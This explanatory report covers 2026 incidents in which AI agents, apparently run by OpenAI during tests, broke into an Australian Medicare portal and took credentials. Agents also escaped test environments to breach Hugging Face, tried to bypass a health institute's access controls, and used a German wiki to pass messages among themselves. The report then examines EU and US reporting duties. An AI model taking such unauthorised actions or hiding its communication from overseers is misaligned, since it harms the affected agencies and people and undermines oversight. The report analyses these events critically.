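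The news took about four more days to reach the prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute, although the Signals Directorate, which is part of the government's cyber defence, already knew. One likely reason is that the directorate was treating the message as OpenAI had labelled it. Security teams rank vulnerabilities by how dangerous they are, and a flaw in an old portal full of public statistics would not rank high. Ministers were concerned that an AI agent had found and used the flaw without anyone asking it to, which such a ranking does not take into account.

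The agency also took 12 days to take up OpenAI's offer of a briefing. At first it had good reason to be cautious, since any organisation that receives an email from a stranger about a break-in should check that the sender is genuine. By 15 September its staff had confirmed the flaw themselves, which largely removed that reason, but the agency waited another week before contacting the company. Gallagher said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until the technical briefing on 22 September. An earlier call might have given it that confidence sooner.

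Albanese criticised both the delay and the manner of the notification. The late decision to write caused about three times as much delay as the poor choice of address, although the address attracted more ridicule. If OpenAI had telephoned the National Cyber Security Coordinator on 10 September, the prime minister's office might have known nine days earlier. If it had sent the same email to the same inbox on 12 August, everyone in the Australian government who later heard of the incident would probably have heard 29 days earlier.

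OpenAI left the announcement to the government. Services Australia had not yet answered OpenAI's email when the company published its first six misalignment reports on 16 September, but the reports did not include the Medicare incident. ITPro describes the six as other cases.

### What the first email got wrong

In the email, OpenAI told Services Australia that its model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI said its review had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". It also reported no evidence that the model had deleted data or kept a way to regain access.

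OpenAI published a longer account, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), on 28 September (29 September in Australia). It wrote that the model had retrieved credentials from Services Australia, as well as internal files and aggregate statistics, and that it had run commands, written files and reviewed source code. According to both accounts, the model did not reach any individual's medical records.

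The trade press noticed the change immediately. iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* suggested that the change might explain the government's alarm.

Credentials are passwords, keys and similar secrets that let a person or program into a system. They can keep working after someone repairs the flaw that exposed them, and they may open other systems as well. An agency that learns its credentials were copied should therefore replace them immediately and check where else they work, but it can reasonably attend to other things first if it has read that there is no evidence of copying. OpenAI's email was therefore wrong on a point that affected what Services Australia should do next, and the public correction came 19 days later.

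The original sentence may have been accurate when OpenAI wrote it, because "no evidence" means only that the reviewers had found none so far. Perhaps they knew that the model had read settings files and only later saw that these contained credentials. A careful reader of the email might have replaced any passwords in those files anyway. It is unclear what the credentials gave access to. If they worked only on the Medicare portal, the danger ended when the government closed the portal and moved the data elsewhere.

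It is also unclear when OpenAI found the mistake and whether it told the government before it told the public. The briefing on 22 September would have been a natural time to tell the government. But two days later, an OpenAI spokesperson told Information Age that the information accessed "included aggregate health statistics and internal file names", and did not mention credentials. The word "included" makes this statement technically compatible with the later account, but a reader would not have guessed that it left out anything more serious. A developer that finds such a mistake should send the affected agency a new message identifying the sentence it is correcting, so that the agency does not have to find the change by comparing two documents.

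### The other Australian agencies

When Albanese announced the breach, he named three more bodies whose websites OpenAI's agents might have accessed: Victoria's health department, the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics body. Marles said these contacts appeared to have been "entirely normal" and to have involved only public information. The account OpenAI gave four days later is hard to reconcile with that description.

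In New South Wales, a model used the crime bureau's public mapping tool to research crime statistics. The system also returned its configuration, information about the site, and operational records such as logs. Whether this was unauthorised is debatable, because the public tool supplies the credentials that a visitor's browser uses to request data. The bureau presumably did not mean to publish its logs, but the model does not appear to have bypassed a barrier to get them. OpenAI says the model did not access any individual's crime records.

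The Victorian case looks more serious. Agents found an exposed access key and used it to query the reporting system of the Victorian Agency for Health Information. They retrieved aggregate survey statistics and details of how the system was configured, but no medical records or identifiable survey responses. OpenAI wrote that it was unclear how much of this the agents should have been able to see, because that depends on the agency's access policies.

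At the Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded statistics that appear to have been public already. They also tried to get around the institute's access controls and failed. OpenAI concluded that the institute's systems had not been compromised. According to the tabled documents, the agent made this attempt to reach non-public medical data immediately before the Medicare breach, and moved on to Services Australia when it failed.

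A sensible rule would be for developers to report a failed intrusion attempt when it belongs to the same run as a successful one. Internet-facing systems receive failed attempts all the time, and no agency would want a formal notice about each one. But if developers reported only successful intrusions, the institute would not be told about this attempt, which began an episode that ended with access to another federal agency's server. The institute would want to know that its controls had held, and investigators would want to know that the agent had looked for a second target after being blocked at the first. The institute's own records might not have led it to OpenAI, because the agents had partly worked through third-party browsing and download services.

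The different treatment of the four bodies also shows a weakness in notifying each victim separately. OpenAI said in September that it had "notified the organizations", without giving dates. A security team that is told only about its own website sees a small technical problem in a system that holds mostly public data. Someone has to compare the messages to see that one company's agents had been testing the limits of federal and state systems in the same month. OpenAI had the information to do this from mid-August. A national cyber authority could have done it too, but only after hearing about all of the cases.

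The number of affected websites is slightly uncertain. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports "at least five", one more than OpenAI listed in its post, but does not name a fifth agency. The higher figure may count the Victorian health department and the Victorian Agency for Health Information separately. Kwon told parliament on 6 October that OpenAI had found no Australian incidents beyond those already public.

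### Early notice or a complete account

OpenAI gave much the same reason for its delay each time someone asked. In September it attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". In its 28 September post, it said it had intended to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, said that companies must report incidents promptly, fully and to the right place, and that OpenAI's report had met none of these requirements. But it is hard to report both promptly and fully, because on the day a company finds an intrusion it will usually not yet know everything the agent did, and waiting until it does will usually make the report late.

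Waiting has some advantages. OpenAI's email named the affected web page and data file and explained how the flaw worked, which must have helped Services Australia confirm it. Even with those details, the agency did not confirm it until the fifth day. Staff might have taken longer to get to a vague warning on 12 August, or dismissed it as a hoax.

OpenAI also had many messages to prepare, and by October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents. If it had written to the owner of every website that an automated search flagged, some owners would have spent days investigating an agent that had only read public pages. The downloads from the Institute of Health and Welfare could easily have caused such a false alarm.

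But OpenAI could not have produced a complete account by itself. It needed the Victorian agency's access policies to judge whether its agents had seen anything they should not have. Only Services Australia could check its own logs for signs that somebody else had used the same flaw. Organisations often delete logs after a fixed period, so a developer that waits may lose evidence it needs.

The 29-day delay also had little benefit, at least in this case, because the email OpenAI eventually sent was still wrong about the credentials. If OpenAI had sent the same email on 12 August, mistake included, Services Australia could have closed the flaw about four weeks sooner, and the mistake could still have been corrected afterwards.

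Ministers made a similar choice when they waited until after the technical briefing to tell the public. Their position differed from OpenAI's, though, because Services Australia could act on incomplete information by taking the portal offline, while the public could not act on it at all. Speaking early was also riskier for ministers. Marles' remark about "entirely normal" contacts, made two days after the briefing, shows what can happen when an official describes an unfinished investigation in public. A private notice carries much less of this risk, because the sender can list what it has not yet established and the recipient does not have to repeat any of it.

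The best answer to Charlton's demands is the sequence Arnold and Llerena suggested, a simple notice followed by a thorough report. In a case like this, the notice should go out within days and list the unanswered questions, and the report should mark any corrections to the notice. Kwon came close to this position at the October hearing, when he said OpenAI had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

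Other cases from the same summer suggest that earlier notification was practical. Anthropic started searching its records and, four days later, began notifying the organisations its models had entered. If OpenAI had written to Services Australia four days after its internal record of 12 August, the message would have arrived by 16 August, 25 days earlier than it did. OpenAI had told Hugging Face about its agents' likely role on the day it made the connection. Hugging Face was already looking for the culprit, whereas Services Australia had noticed nothing. That difference in pressure may explain why OpenAI treated the two victims so differently within a month, but it is a poor reason to tell one later than the other.

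### The October hearing

Kwon appeared before parliament's joint select committee on AI in Sydney on 6 October. The committee's chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon agreed that OpenAI "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner", and said a company in this position should also use the right channels so that several parts of a government learn what is happening. This went further than the apology of 28 September because Kwon accepted that OpenAI had sent the email to the wrong recipient as well as too late.

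He described the breach as "not super-sophisticated" and suggested that Australian organisations spend more on protecting their websites, because others might use agents to attack them deliberately. The advice was awkward coming from OpenAI, but the government had said something similar about the portal. Marles had compared its security to a fence that was not particularly high, and Gallagher had asked for the data to be moved from the old system to the government's better-protected open data site.

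Aaron Violi, the opposition's technology spokesman, asked whether OpenAI's employees had used AI to write the notification email. Kwon said he did not think so but would check. A few days later, according to Antena 3, Guardian Australia reported that OpenAI's security and legal teams had used AI for parts of the email, including its wording and formatting. A source familiar with the matter said people had checked the final text and sent it.

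Using AI to polish an email does not make its contents less accurate, and Kwon had left room for correction. The reported involvement of the legal team is more interesting because it suggests that somebody at OpenAI saw the incident as more than a routine software flaw. That does not fit well with Kwon's evidence that the company had treated it as a technical matter. But lawyers may routinely check every such message, in which case their involvement means little.

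Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that the company had looked for cases in which its models interacted with Australian government systems without authorisation and had found none. He said it would notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner" if it detected misaligned activity. Both companies said they would welcome mandatory reporting of AI-related incidents, which the government was considering.

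### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's post of 28 September combined changes it said it had already made with promises about the future:

- **Internet access:** OpenAI said it had blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned. Models there now work with stored copies of web pages.
- **Monitoring:** OpenAI said that its current systems would have detected the June activity and called staff to review it urgently.
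- **Training:** It paused training and evaluation that involve tool use for its most capable models, until it is confident that it has added enough safeguards.
- **Notification:** It promised to inform authorities quickly and directly if it finds that its models have attacked other government platforms.
- **Cooperation:** It offered to help Australia develop practical ways for developers and governments to identify, disclose and respond to such incidents, and to help strengthen the country's cyber defences.
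- **Parliament:** It undertook to send Kwon to the October hearing.

Kwon's appearance fulfilled the last promise. He apologised again and described new internal measures, White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The day after the post, Albanese said that OpenAI had been very constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). His statement is useful evidence of cooperation because he had sharply criticised the company five days earlier, but it covers only the period after the breach became public.

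OpenAI has also continued to search its records. Around the time of the hearing, it said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes of data, with around 7,000 dedicated processors. Kwon said the share of the company's computing power used to improve alignment had risen substantially, to a "low double-digit percentage". These are the company's own figures, and they measure effort. A regulator would also want to know what fraction of the old runs OpenAI has now checked and how many incidents the models miss.

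If the claim about monitoring is correct, it matters more than any other item on the list, because the intrusion went unnoticed for 54 of the 97 days. But faster alerts will shorten the delay only if the people who receive them stop the run and tell the owner of the affected system. After the June alert about OpenAI's hacking tests, the on-call team advised that the run could continue.

The promise to notify authorities directly had not been tested in Australia by the time of the hearing, since OpenAI reported no new cases there. The promise also does not specify how many days "quickly" allows or which office in Canberra OpenAI should notify. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would send fuller answers to its technical questions later.

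## Does EU law require developers to report incidents in internal tests?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. But the duty applies to models on the EU market, and the Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches that market, so the duty probably doesn't cover incidents that involve only unreleased models. The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify because it involved both a released model and an unreleased one, and lawyers disagree about it. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information but had not found that either had broken the law.

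### The duty in Article 55

Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are companies that develop the most advanced models and place them on the market. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the dangers these providers must address.

These providers must "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. They report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act does not define "undue delay" in days.

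The duty to track incidents works against the incentive not to search for them, because a developer that never looks at its old logs may have trouble showing that it tracks incidents. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, explains that the Commission expects providers to set up tracking before anything goes wrong, because companies often lose or overwrite evidence before they notice an incident.

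The duty to report has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, with special rules for models already on the market by then. The AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. News reports sometimes confused the two dates. A Reuters story of 31 July, published in The Financial Express as *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, said the Act "kicks in on Aug 2". A reader could easily have concluded that no duty to report existed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face three weeks earlier.

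The Hugging Face breach and the takeover of the German wiki both happened in the year between those dates, when developers already had the reporting duty but the Commission could not yet fine them for breaching it. Nobody has tested whether the Commission can now fine a company for a report that was already late before August 2026. A company that still has not reported an old incident is in a weaker position, because its failure to report has continued since the Commission gained the power to fine.

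Article 55's reporting duty for general-purpose models is separate from the one in Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems, the Act's category for AI in certain sensitive uses. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and within 15 days at most. The European Commission (2025) states in its draft guidance on Article 73 that the guidance does not cover the duty for general-purpose models.

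A developer that tests its own model's hacking ability is not supplying a high-risk system, so Article 73 does not require it to report incidents in those tests. Both articles could apply to one incident if another company had built a high-risk product on the developer's model. The product's maker would then report to a national authority, and the model's developer would report to the AI Office.

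The draft guidance still helps with Article 55, because both articles use the same definition of a serious incident. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission considers an indirect link between the AI system and the harm to be enough. For example, a wrong medical analysis counts even if it harms the patient only through a later clinical decision. The same reasoning would probably cover an agent exposing a password that someone else then uses to do damage.

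### Which incidents are serious

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows the Act as the EU amended it in July, lists them as follows:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
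- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- the infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list does not include unauthorised access to a computer, loss of control over a model or near misses. If an agent breaks into a company's computers, reads some files and leaves, that counts as a serious incident only if it leads to one of the four harms.

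The Code of Practice, the voluntary code that providers can use to show that they meet the Act, goes further. According to act legal, it sets these deadlines for the first report:

| What happened | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
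| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

For critical infrastructure and deaths, it is enough to reasonably suspect that the model was the cause. The weights in the second row are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.

Article 3(49) has no counterpart to the five-day deadline. Developers that sign the Code promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach whether or not it leads to one of the four harms, while the Act covers a breach only if it does. OpenAI has signed the full Code, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A break-in by one of its agents could therefore trigger a deadline under the Code even if lawyers still disagreed about whether the Act applied.

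The first report covers the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the provider's response, and any action the provider recommends that the authorities take. The provider reports what it knows and records what is missing. It then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The complete account also includes an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns the provider has noticed, such as earlier near misses. Providers must keep the documents for at least five years.

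Under rules like these, a developer could not cite an unfinished investigation as a reason to send nothing for weeks, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case.

The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* explains that the form's fields follow the Code and that providers can use it to show that they comply with Article 55(1)(c). According to act legal, the form has no clear field for whether a report is the first, an update or the final one. An official who receives a form without a root cause might not know whether the analysis is still to come. The Commission also says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal is not certain that this will hold in practice.

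The developer writes the root cause analysis about its own model. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation. The Commission could therefore receive a complete report on time and still know only what the developer had found. The public was in a similar position before METR and Redwood examined the Hugging Face records.

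### Did the Hugging Face breach cause a listed harm?

No one is known to have died or been injured because of the breach. It also probably does not count as a disruption of critical infrastructure. Even if that term covered a website that many developers rely on, the disruption would have to be irreversible. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, but Hardwareluxx reports that the attack did not affect other customer-facing models, datasets or packages on the site.

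Infringement of fundamental rights is a more plausible ground for reporting. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, so an intrusion could qualify if it exposed people's data in breach of data protection law. The agents may have done this, since they used exposed credentials and entered accounts on several services.

Hugging Face also had to investigate the attack and replace credentials, which costs money. It is uncertain whether this cost is serious harm to property, because Article 3(49) gives no figure for when harm becomes serious.

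The Code is clearer. Agents entered a company's live systems without permission, which is a cyberattack in any ordinary sense. Even if the five-day deadline covers only attacks on a developer's own models and equipment, as a developer might argue, the incident would probably qualify, because the same agents had first taken control of OpenAI's internal software store.

### Were the models on the market?

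Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay. One of the two models behind the agents, GPT-5.6 Sol, was available to customers by 12 July, while the breach was under way, and OpenAI presumably offered it in the EU as elsewhere. Arnold and Llerena note that the other model, the research prototype, was unreleased.

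The European Commission's older *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) makes the prototype's position slightly less clear. It states that a model can also count as being on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and then makes that system available or puts it into service. The exception for models that a company uses only for internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. On a quick reading, this would bring any sufficiently powerful in-house model under the Act.

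Under the EU AI Act, a company puts a system into service when it first supplies the system for its intended purpose, either to a user or for its own use in the EU. A hacking test by an American company on its own servers hardly fits that definition. The result might be different if a developer gave an unreleased model to staff in an EU office for their daily work, because the company would then be using the model in the EU for its intended purpose.

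The definition of a serious incident covers harm that a system leads to "directly or indirectly", so the released model need not have acted alone. According to TNW, OpenAI said that the prototype was chiefly responsible for the breach. But if GPT-5.6 Sol contributed, OpenAI could probably not avoid the duty to report by showing that the prototype contributed more. If the agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol only worked on test tasks unrelated to the attack, their presence in the same test would do little to prove that the model contributed.

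### Does the exemption for testing apply?

Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before their developer places them on the market. This exclusion covers the prototype's tests but, as worded, not tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. OpenAI might argue that the tested version was a different model because some of the safeguards in its public products had been switched off. That argument seems weak, because switching safeguards on or off does not obviously create a new model.

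The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) gives the prototype further protection. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Article 2(6) also exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. OpenAI could try to rely on this exemption too, though a regulator might question whether a commercial developer's prototype serves only science.

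Article 2(8) ends with an exception: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." This exception could apply because OpenAI's agents attacked real companies over the internet. The argument against it is that OpenAI had designed a closed test and the agents got out. The Act describes a plan for real-world testing as a document that sets out the test's objectives, method, geographical area, duration and monitoring. That suggests real-world testing means an organised trial that a developer chooses to hold outside the laboratory, which would not include an escape.

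One could answer that the exemption exists because laboratory tests do not affect outsiders, and that this reason no longer holds once an agent leaves the laboratory. It makes no difference to the victim whether the developer planned the contact.

Even if this answer is right, the exception only removes the exemption for testing. It does not mean the prototype has been placed on the market, and Article 55 imposes its duty on providers of models with systemic risk that the Act covers. Article 3(63), as IAPP describes it, would still exclude a model used for prototyping. Anyone arguing that the duty applies to an incident involving only an unreleased model has to overcome all of these obstacles.

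Other cases from 2026 would test the exception differently because the agents did not have to escape to reach the internet. Anthropic's test environment was open to the internet by mistake, so its agents were in real-world conditions from the start. In the Medicare case, OpenAI deliberately gave a model internet access to research a question. A developer that sends an agent onto the live internet will find it harder to claim that it was running a closed laboratory test, whatever the task.

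### Three views of the breach

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The simplest argument for both points is that the breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a model on the market, so the AI Office can connect the reporting duty to it. If a developer ran the same test with only a prototype, the authorities would probably have no right to a report.

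Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep takes the opposite view. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, he argues that the breach likely falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts tests before release and Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models on the market. He describes the affected model as unreleased and does not discuss GPT-5.6 Sol. His argument is convincing for the prototype, but it does not show that OpenAI had no reporting duty at all.

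Küsters is right that the wider problem is structural. Developers run their most demanding tests of a model's abilities before release, so an exemption for that period covers some of the most dangerous tests. He contrasts this with aviation, where independent accident investigators look into test flights as well as certified operations.

A Commission official took a third position, which Euronews reported and Hardwareluxx summarised. The official said the AI Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. This reading fits the Act's purpose better than its wording, because neither Article 2(8) nor Article 55 makes effects on the market a condition. It would also be awkward for a developer to apply, because in the first days the company may not know where the affected systems are or who uses them, and so could not tell whether it had a duty to report.

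GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the incident probably brought OpenAI within Article 55, as long as the breach caused one of the listed harms. That condition is the weak point in this reading. Much of the dispute concerns the exemption for tests, but even if a court found that a released model was on the market, it would still have to find a serious harm to rights or property. There was much less doubt under the Code that OpenAI had to report.

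OpenAI connected its agents with the breach on 20 July and informed the Commission within about a day. If the Code's five days ran from 20 July, it had until 25 July. It is not known whether its briefing contained everything that a first report requires. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 23 and 24 July, so five days would have ended on 28 or 29 July. The Commission heard from Anthropic before 30 July, so the company may have met the deadline or narrowly missed it, if the deadline applied to it at all.

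### The report on the German wiki

OpenAI also filed an incident report on DSEwiki, the dormant German site that its agents used to pass messages between themselves. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed in September that the report had arrived but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. TNW described it as the first serious incident report of the new enforcement period.

The listed harms are even harder to find here than in the Hugging Face case. The agents stole nothing, and no one has demonstrated measurable damage, according to TNW. A site owner might have to delete thousands of messages from a wiki that few people still visited, which would be a nuisance but hardly serious harm to property. Fundamental rights would be at issue only if the posts or the takeover had exposed somebody's personal data.

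Whether the five-day deadline applies is also doubtful, because OpenAI described the activity as misalignment rather than a security incident. TNW points out that the Code sets no obvious reporting deadline for misalignment that causes no concrete harm.

It is also not publicly known which model ran these agents, or whether it was on the market in the spring. If it was, Article 2(8) does not apply. If it was not, OpenAI could rely on the same exemptions as for the Hugging Face prototype, but its claim to have been running a closed test would be weaker, since the agents spent two months on a public website. The affected site was in Germany, so the Commission would not need to look for a connection with the EU, though an incident on a dormant wiki has almost no effect on the EU market.

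OpenAI may have filed the report because it decided that the incident was serious after all, or because it saw the incident as a sign of a wider pattern that it should report under the Code. It may also have filed as a precaution, since reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing and OpenAI had already lost some trust by staying silent. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has stated the legal basis for the report, so the report does not show that either believes the Act required it.

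The filing date matters because the duty is to report without undue delay. Reuters found that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed the story on 5 September. If OpenAI told the Commission soon after its leadership learned of the episode, it informed the Commission much sooner than the public. If it filed only after outside researchers published their findings, those researchers effectively started the reporting process. The public cannot tell which happened because the Commission will not reveal the date.

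Regnier said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" and asked companies to be precise about the measures they plan to take. He also said the Commission remained in close contact with OpenAI.

### The requests for information

On 29 August, three days after OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on the Hugging Face breach, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. A legal briefing on Mondaq describes two sets of requests:

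- **Safety and security:** These went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models and asked about security, independent evaluations, and how companies monitor their models once they are on the market.
- **Training data and copyright:** These went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

The copyright requests are not directly related to agent incidents, so a company that received one in August was not necessarily suspected of losing control of a model.

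The Commission has not named the recipients of the requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, but Constantin's outlet had not verified that report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed only that the requests went to leading developers around the world.

She also said that the Commission had left some providers out because it had been in close dialogue with them in recent months, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). If OpenAI and Anthropic did receive requests, this is a little surprising, since both had been talking to Brussels since July. It would also mean that voluntary briefings did not protect them from a formal demand. Perhaps the Commission's dialogue with the companies it left out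 had been more productive. It is not known whether Google or Meta received a request.

On 9 October, Virkkunen told the scientific panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office, that the questions on security included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The summer's incidents raised this issue, and asking about it also allows the Commission to examine those incidents without first proving that any developer had to report one.

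Besides reporting, Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, release or use, and to protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The Commission could argue that a company that can't keep agents inside a test is failing in one of these duties for the models it sells. A developer would respond that Article 2(8) still exempts tests of unreleased models, an objection that Constantin reports lawyers have made. But a developer with released models would be taking a risk if it treated the exemption as permission not to answer the Commission at all.

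Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any further information it needs to assess whether they comply (European Commission, *Article 91*). A request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. A company's lawyers can reply for it, but the company remains responsible if the reply is incomplete or misleading.

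Hardwareluxx distinguishes simple requests from those the Commission makes by formal decision, and notes that it is not public which kind OpenAI and Anthropic received. Mondaq connects this distinction with the rules for AI systems, under which a company need not answer a simple request. Article 91 makes no such distinction and requires the provider to "supply the information requested". It is safer for model developers to treat every Article 91 request as binding.

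### What the Commission can do next

If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself under Article 92, after consulting the board of member states' representatives. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The European Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Before requesting access, the AI Office may question the developer about "the internal testing of the model" and its internal safeguards. The Act therefore provides for some discussion of internal tests, even though it exempts many tests from its rules.

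The Commission could not reconstruct what a model's agents did in July by evaluating the model in November. It would need logs, which it would have to request under Article 91. That article lets it demand information only from the model's provider, so the Commission could not use it to obtain independent records from a victim or a cloud provider.

The Commission can also require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. According to Mondaq, companies that build a developer's model into their own products can lodge a complaint with the AI Office. An organisation whose only connection with a model is that an agent broke into its systems does not have this specific right to complain, but it could still write to the AI Office.

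Fines for model providers can reach 3% of annual worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. The limit of €7.5 million or 1% that Mondaq mentions for misleading answers comes from the rules for AI systems and does not apply to model providers' fines.

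The Commission can impose these fines if a provider intentionally or negligently:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act, which include the duty to report serious incidents;
- fails to comply with a request for information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers;
- fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested;
- refuses access to a model for an evaluation.

A company could thus avoid a fine for failing to report an incident but still be fined for a misleading answer about it. The August requests therefore matter even if Küsters is right about the Hugging Face breach. An answer to the Commission containing a mistake like the one about credentials in OpenAI's first Medicare email could lead to a fine if the mistake resulted from negligence and the company did not correct it.

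Before deciding on a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. It must consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company has made under the Code. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The first dispute over the testing exemption may therefore arise when a company challenges a fine, which could take years.

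The Commission could clarify the rule for future incidents much sooner. Küsters proposes that it use the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism to explain how developers should report serious incidents in tests before release. Guidance would be quickest, but it could not oblige a developer to report an incident that the Act excludes. Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (30 November 2026) that companies still decide how, when and what to report after their AI breaks out.

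## What must developers report in the United States?

No federal law requires AI developers in general to report agent incidents. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes developers of the most advanced models report a "critical safety incident", but only California's was in force during the summer of 2026. All three states define the term so narrowly that OpenAI arguably did not have to report the Hugging Face breach. The public does not know whether any developer has filed a report with California. The state's attorney general has relied on a subpoena and a lawsuit instead, and the federal inquiries also rest on powers that are not specific to AI.

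### Which developers and models the state laws cover

The three laws share most of their wording. In March 2026, New York's governor signed amendments that aligned the state's RAISE Act with California's SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 that summer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will run their advanced models in those states as well as elsewhere in the country.

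Anyone who has trained, or has begun to train, a "frontier model" has a duty to report. The statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a prototype built on an existing large model starts with that model's count.

In California, a developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", whether or not the model is on sale, and the reporting form has to show whether the incident was associated with internal use. The long argument in Europe about whether OpenAI's research prototype was on the market would therefore be irrelevant in California. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) adds the condition that the model must be developed,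 deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

The laws may have a small gap for models still in their first training run. They define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer whose agent escaped halfway through training could argue that the model had not yet reached the threshold.

Only large frontier developers can be fined for failing to report. These are companies that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report but faces no fine under these laws.

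### What counts as a critical safety incident

All three laws list the same four categories:

- **Stolen or altered weights:** Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
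- **Deception of the developer:** A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer in order "to subvert" the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. Property includes intangible property, so destroyed data could count towards the $1 billion, but a fall in the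 value of a company's shares does not.

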